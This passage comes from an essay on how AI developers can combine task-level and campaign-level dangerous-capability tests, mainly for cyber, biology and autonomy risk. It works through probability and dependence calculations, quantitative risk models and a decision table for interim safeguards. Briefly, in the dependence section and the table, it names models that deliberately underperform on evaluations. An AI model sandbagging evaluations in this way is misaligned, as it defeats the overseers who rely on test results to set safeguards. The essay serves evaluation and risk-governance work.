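With these figures, weighing probabilities leads to the same decisions as acting on either positive result. It also needs few campaigns, because a campaign can't change the decision once a model has passed the tasks. The probability would be 83% after a successful campaign and 18% after a failed one, and both are above the 9% threshold.

A campaign-level test becomes useful again if the developer has a second, more burdensome safeguard, such as delaying release. If failing to delay a dangerous model is only three times as bad as delaying a safe one, a delay is justified when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 25%. A model that succeeds at the task-level tests would then get the lighter safeguard immediately, and the developer would use the campaign result to decide whether to delay release.

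### When the tests are not independent

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent among dangerous models and among harmless ones. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that researchers often assume this because it simplifies the mathematics, although real tests may be correlated. Task and campaign tests of AI are probably correlated, because a generally better model tends to do better at both, and a model that deliberately underperforms may do so on both.

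*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is better at detecting the disease in people who tested positive on the first and worse in people who tested negative. Likewise, if task and campaign results are positively dependent, a campaign is less likely to detect a dangerous capability in models that failed the tasks than its overall record suggests.

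If the extent of the dependence is known, the correction is simple. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of a disease in sheep, gives the formula for cases where both tests must be positive:

*Share of real cases detected = detection rate of test 1 × detection rate of test 2 + covariance*

The covariance measures how much more often the tests agree than they would by chance. In the invented example, the product is 66.5%, and dependence could raise it to 70% or lower it to 65%. Without knowing the covariance, the developer can still work out how far the probabilities of danger could move:

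| Task-level test | Campaign | Probability of danger if independent | Possible range if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 83% | 74% to 100% |
| Pass | Fail | 18% | 15% to 20% |
| Fail | Pass | 27% | 0% to 100% |
| Fail | Fail | 2% | 0% to 7% |

Applying the safeguard is a safe decision after a task-level pass and a campaign failure, since the whole range is above 9%. But a task-level failure followed by a completed campaign is very hard to interpret. That combination is rare, so its probability depends almost entirely on how the two tests are related.

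Dependence causes larger errors when a developer counts several similar tests. Suppose the model fails on a second range with the same 30% and 90% failure rates. Treating the two failures as independent lowers the probability of danger from 18% to 7%, and the developer drops the safeguard. But if the same weak scaffold caused both failures, the second adds no information, so the probability stays at 18% and the developer should keep the safeguard. A reasonable precaution is to count tests that share a scaffold, a budget or a type of target as one test until there is evidence that they can fail for different reasons.

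A Bayesian network can represent such shared causes. It is a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence others, and the probabilities for each variable depend on the states of those that influence it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using these networks to combine benchmarks, red-teaming, incident data and expert opinion. A developer could add "quality of elicitation" as a variable that affects both tests, so that poor results from one weak set-up aren't counted as two independent signs of low risk. The network still needs data that often doesn't exist, and it can't determine how much risk is tolerable, which Jackson and colleagues call "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

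### Quantitative risk models

The most detailed attempt to supply such probabilities comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model estimates yearly damage:

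*Expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker completed the previous one. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Murray and colleagues first estimated every factor for attackers without useful AI, mostly from historical data. Experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The benchmarks were Cybench and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

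Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, then discussed and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 role-playing five experts with different backgrounds. A simulation repeatedly sampled from all the estimates to produce a range for total damage.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios. Expected damage fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the simulated experts thought AI might hinder skilled attackers. These experts also gave narrower ranges than the historical estimates had, which lowered the averages and may account for part of the decrease.

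The ransomware model can also help testers choose which skills to test. Without AI, attackers were more likely to fail at gaining higher privileges than at moving between machines. With the AI of late 2025, they were more likely to fail at moving between machines, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account of the project. A tester with time for one more evaluation could test the step that now holds attackers back.

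These models are still a poor basis for a release decision, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers that way. Where they could be compared, the human and simulated experts largely agreed on the chances of completing each step. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the estimated increase in total damage could differ more than tenfold.

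Neither benchmark is a campaign-level test, so the risk models forecast campaigns from task scores, and these forecasts have not been checked against campaign results. Cybench is also saturated, so estimates based on it can't distinguish the newest AI models. SaferAI has not yet tested the risk models against real incidents, and they assume defenders don't adapt. It plans to add cyber ranges, transcripts and incident records.

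*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, criticises the usual assumption that a risk model's parameters are independent. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Correcting for this is hard because a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be related. The report also observes that risk models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so they tend to produce lower bounds. A developer deciding whether a threshold has been crossed needs an upper bound.

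A commenter on SaferAI's account argued that experts would do better to estimate total damage directly, because multiplying narrow estimates can leave out important reactions, such as the number of attackers growing once attacks become profitable. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that their answers show where they disagree, but that it would like to use both methods. Using both seems right, because if the direct estimate were much higher than the calculated one, the model would probably be missing something important.

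Experts have less to estimate when a model covers only one threat. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) studies malware that spreads by itself and destroys data. It estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the powerful exploits such worms need, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The estimates are rough because each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, a forecast that Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative.

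### What to do with each pair of results

Until better numbers exist, a developer can decide in advance how to respond to each combination:

| Result | Likely causes | Next test | Interim safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | The ability is real, or both tests are too easy | A harder target with active defenders, or an uplift trial | Full safeguards for the threshold, with access for vetted users only |
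| Task high, campaign low | Poor planning or recovery, one missing skill, a weak set-up, or memorised puzzles | Restart near the stall with more help; rerun with a better scaffold and budget; add a skilled operator | Monitoring and limits on the most dangerous skills; no release of the weights |
| Task low, campaign high | An easy target, an unplanned route, refusals on the tasks, or tasks that cover the wrong skills | Read the successful runs, then repeat on a new target without the shortcut | The same as for two high results, until testers can explain the success |
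| Both low | The ability is absent, the model held back, or both tests are too hard | Retest with refusals removed, and with a version trained to do its best | Ordinary safeguards, with a date for retesting |

Two low results are less reassuring for an open-weight model, because its developer can't add safeguards after release. If missing a dangerous capability would be 50 times as bad as adding a needless safeguard, the developer should add safeguards when the probability of a dangerous capability is above about 2%. In the invented example, two low results leave that probability at just under 2% if the tests are independent and up to 7% if they are not.

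In cybersecurity, both kinds of test are cheap enough to run on every major model, so it is practical to act on a positive result from either. How much weight to give a failed campaign-level test should depend on the threat. Failure is fairly good evidence that a novice could not hand over a whole attack to the model. It is much weaker evidence that the model could not help someone build a worm, because Halstead and Righetti found that writing the exploit is far harder than the rest of the work. A high score on exploit tasks against real software could be enough by itself to justify safeguards against worms.

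Biology has no full campaign test, so laboratory uplift trials must serve as the confirming test. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) say that variable data and the role of hands-on knowledge make uplift hard to measure. Written tests are now a weak screen as well. If harmless and dangerous models pass them equally often, a pass should not change the risk estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows how a developer could use a trial result. It estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped to create satisfactory attack plans, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1% without further safeguards. The upper estimate is 13%. The trial with 153 novices makes a 10-point gain unlikely for mid-2025 models,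 but it tested only harmless tasks. Since a new trial may take a year, developers should choose interim safeguards that they can keep in place that long.

When autonomy tests conflict, the model has usually scored high on automatically graded research but done poorly on real work. Several automatically graded benchmarks should count as closely related evidence, since models may do well on all of them for the same reason. The next test should record the model's work on real projects, including every point at which a person had to step in. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that evaluations identify the human interventions that remain. The decision also has to come earlier than in the other domains, because a model can speed up AI research inside the company before its release. Interim safeguards should therefore start with monitoring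 the model's internal use and limiting what it can change without approval.

### Objections

Cautious rules could flag almost every model as dangerous. In the invented example, acting on either positive result restricts 74% of models, and 60% of those are harmless. Most of the false alarms come from a task-level test that 60% of harmless models pass, so the best remedy is a better test. If a harder version passed 85% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, the rule would restrict 48% of models. Misses would rise from 45 to 135, but the weighted total of errors would fall by a third, from 4,930 to 3,310. Using light safeguards first also reduces the harm from false alarms, as long as the developer sets a date to review the safeguards.

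Developers can finish some campaign-level tests before a release. Building a test can take months, but running it is cheap, and a developer can reuse a private range for many models. Thirty runs of The Last Ones would cost about $2,550 at the price AISI reported for Opus 4.6. If all thirty failed, the developer could be 95% confident that the completion rate under those conditions was below 10%. Developers can also start testing on early versions of a model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests comparing a new model with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable, and developers could use that comparison to reserve the longest tests for large advances. These steps won't make laboratory trials fast enough, so in biology developers have to put safeguards in place before the trial results arrive.

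A developer that knows how the results will be combined can choose tests that make safeguards less likely to be required. If the rule requires safeguards only when a model succeeds on every test, the developer can add difficult campaigns. A dangerous model with a 70% chance of completing each of three ranges would complete all three only 34% of the time, if the results were independent. If one success is enough to require safeguards, the developer can leave tests out. If the rule uses probabilities, the developer can choose a low starting estimate that the model is dangerous.

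One protection is to fix the tests, pass marks and starting probabilities before anyone sees a score, and to publish every result, including those from abandoned tests. Keeping the rule secret would not help, because the developer usually applies it. Outside testers should also choose some of the tests and keep them private. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that companies now often define the scope of outside testing themselves and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. It proposes that the US government require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses, and offer liability protection to developers that submit their models and address the risks testers find.
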